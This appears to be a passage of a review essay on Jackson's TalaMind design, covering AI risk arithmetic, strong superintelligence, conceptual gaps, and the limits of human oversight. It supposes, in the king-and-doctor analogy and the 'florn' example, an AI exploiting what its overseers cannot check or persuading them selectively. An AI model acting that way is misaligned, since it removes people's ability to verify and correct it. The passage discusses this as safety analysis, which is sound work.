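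The claim must also account for the danger that AI itself adds. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself over the next century without human-level AI, and that such AI would cut this to 4% but add an 8% chance of a catastrophe of its own. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk with AI is 1 − (0.96 × 0.92), or about 11.7%, which is higher than the 10% risk without it. If AI's own risk were only 2%, the total would be about 5.9%, and building it would look sensible.

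Even if human-level AI could save humanity from some threat, that would not justify building an unsafe version. How soon the threat is likely to arrive also matters. If a danger grows over two centuries, people have time to spend decades on safety first.

### Strong superintelligence and conceptual gaps

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains. One way to reach it is through speed and numbers. A thousand copies of a competent engineer, each running a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of engineering in one year, even if a human engineer could follow every thought they had. A more radical possibility is an AI with thoughts that no human could understand, even with unlimited time.

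Jackson asks whether "strong" superintelligence is possible, and in the same part of the book he discusses conceptual gaps and the completeness of human intelligence. Human intelligence is complete if it can in principle understand anything there is to understand, which would rule out strong superintelligence. If it is incomplete, there may be gaps between an AI's concepts and ours that no explanation could close.

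Jackson's account of language gives some support to completeness. He describes higher-level learning as including the invention of new representations and even new languages. For example, someone had to invent the concept of a gene, and schoolchildren now learn it. If people can keep extending their language this way, today's vocabulary does not permanently limit what they can understand.

On the other hand, a dog cannot learn calculus, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if such limits on understanding applied to other animals but not to us. A defender of completeness can reply that people, unlike dogs, can follow any written procedure, given enough time and paper. I think this reply is weaker than it seems, because a person could check every line of an enormous proof without understanding why it works.

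Safety also depends on how long people take to understand an AI's explanation, not just on whether they could understand it in principle. Someone who read 30 pages an hour for eight hours a day would need more than eleven years to read a million-page explanation. If the AI has to act this afternoon, that explanation would help its overseers little more than one they could never understand.

Gaps of either kind make it hard to give good instructions. A medieval king with a modern doctor under his command might get an infection and order the doctor to balance his four humours. The doctor can bleed him, which will probably make him worse, or give him antibiotics and guess that he would approve if he understood. The king cannot ask for antibiotics because he has no concept of bacteria. A superintelligence might have options that fit our concepts just as badly, and instructing it in plain English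 would not remove the problem.

A Tala agent could try to explain the missing concepts, as the doctor could explain bacteria to the king. Doctors eventually learned about bacteria, so the king might too. But until he knows enough to check what the doctor tells him, he has to trust the doctor, who may know very well which explanations will persuade him.

Conceptual gaps could also arise in a system that thinks in English. Suppose an agent invents the word "florn" and adopts the goal "I want to increase the florn of the city". The sentence is grammatical, but an engineer who follows the pointer to the word's definition finds forty more invented words. Designers might forbid the agent from using a new word in a goal until people had understood its definition. This would slow the agent down, which would give its developers a reason to relax the rule.

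### Getting to superintelligence

Jackson describes two paths to superintelligence and discusses TalaMind's role in making it beneficial. The most important choice for his design is whether people build systems they can inspect and then make them more powerful, or build powerful systems by whatever method works and try to understand them afterwards. His warning about black boxes favours building inspectable systems first. Researchers who found that a human-level agent misunderstood "happy" could still correct it, but with a superintelligence they might not get the chance. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that if humans could no longer meaningfully affect whether a superintelligence achieved its goals, promises and threats would not constrain it as they constrain people. Its values would therefore have to be right before it reached that point.

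This plan works best if human-level AI arrives before anything more dangerous, which may not happen. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how the philosopher Susan Schneider criticizes the common assumption that AI progresses in a line from narrow systems to human-level intelligence, then to superintelligence. She points to "savant" systems, which far exceed people in restricted applications but fall far below them elsewhere.

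A savant AI might be brilliant at designing viruses but have no idea what would make a particular person happy. It would fail Jackson's design inspection, so he would not call it human-level AI, but it could still cause a catastrophe. Developers who wanted only its special ability would have little reason to wait for someone to finish Tala.
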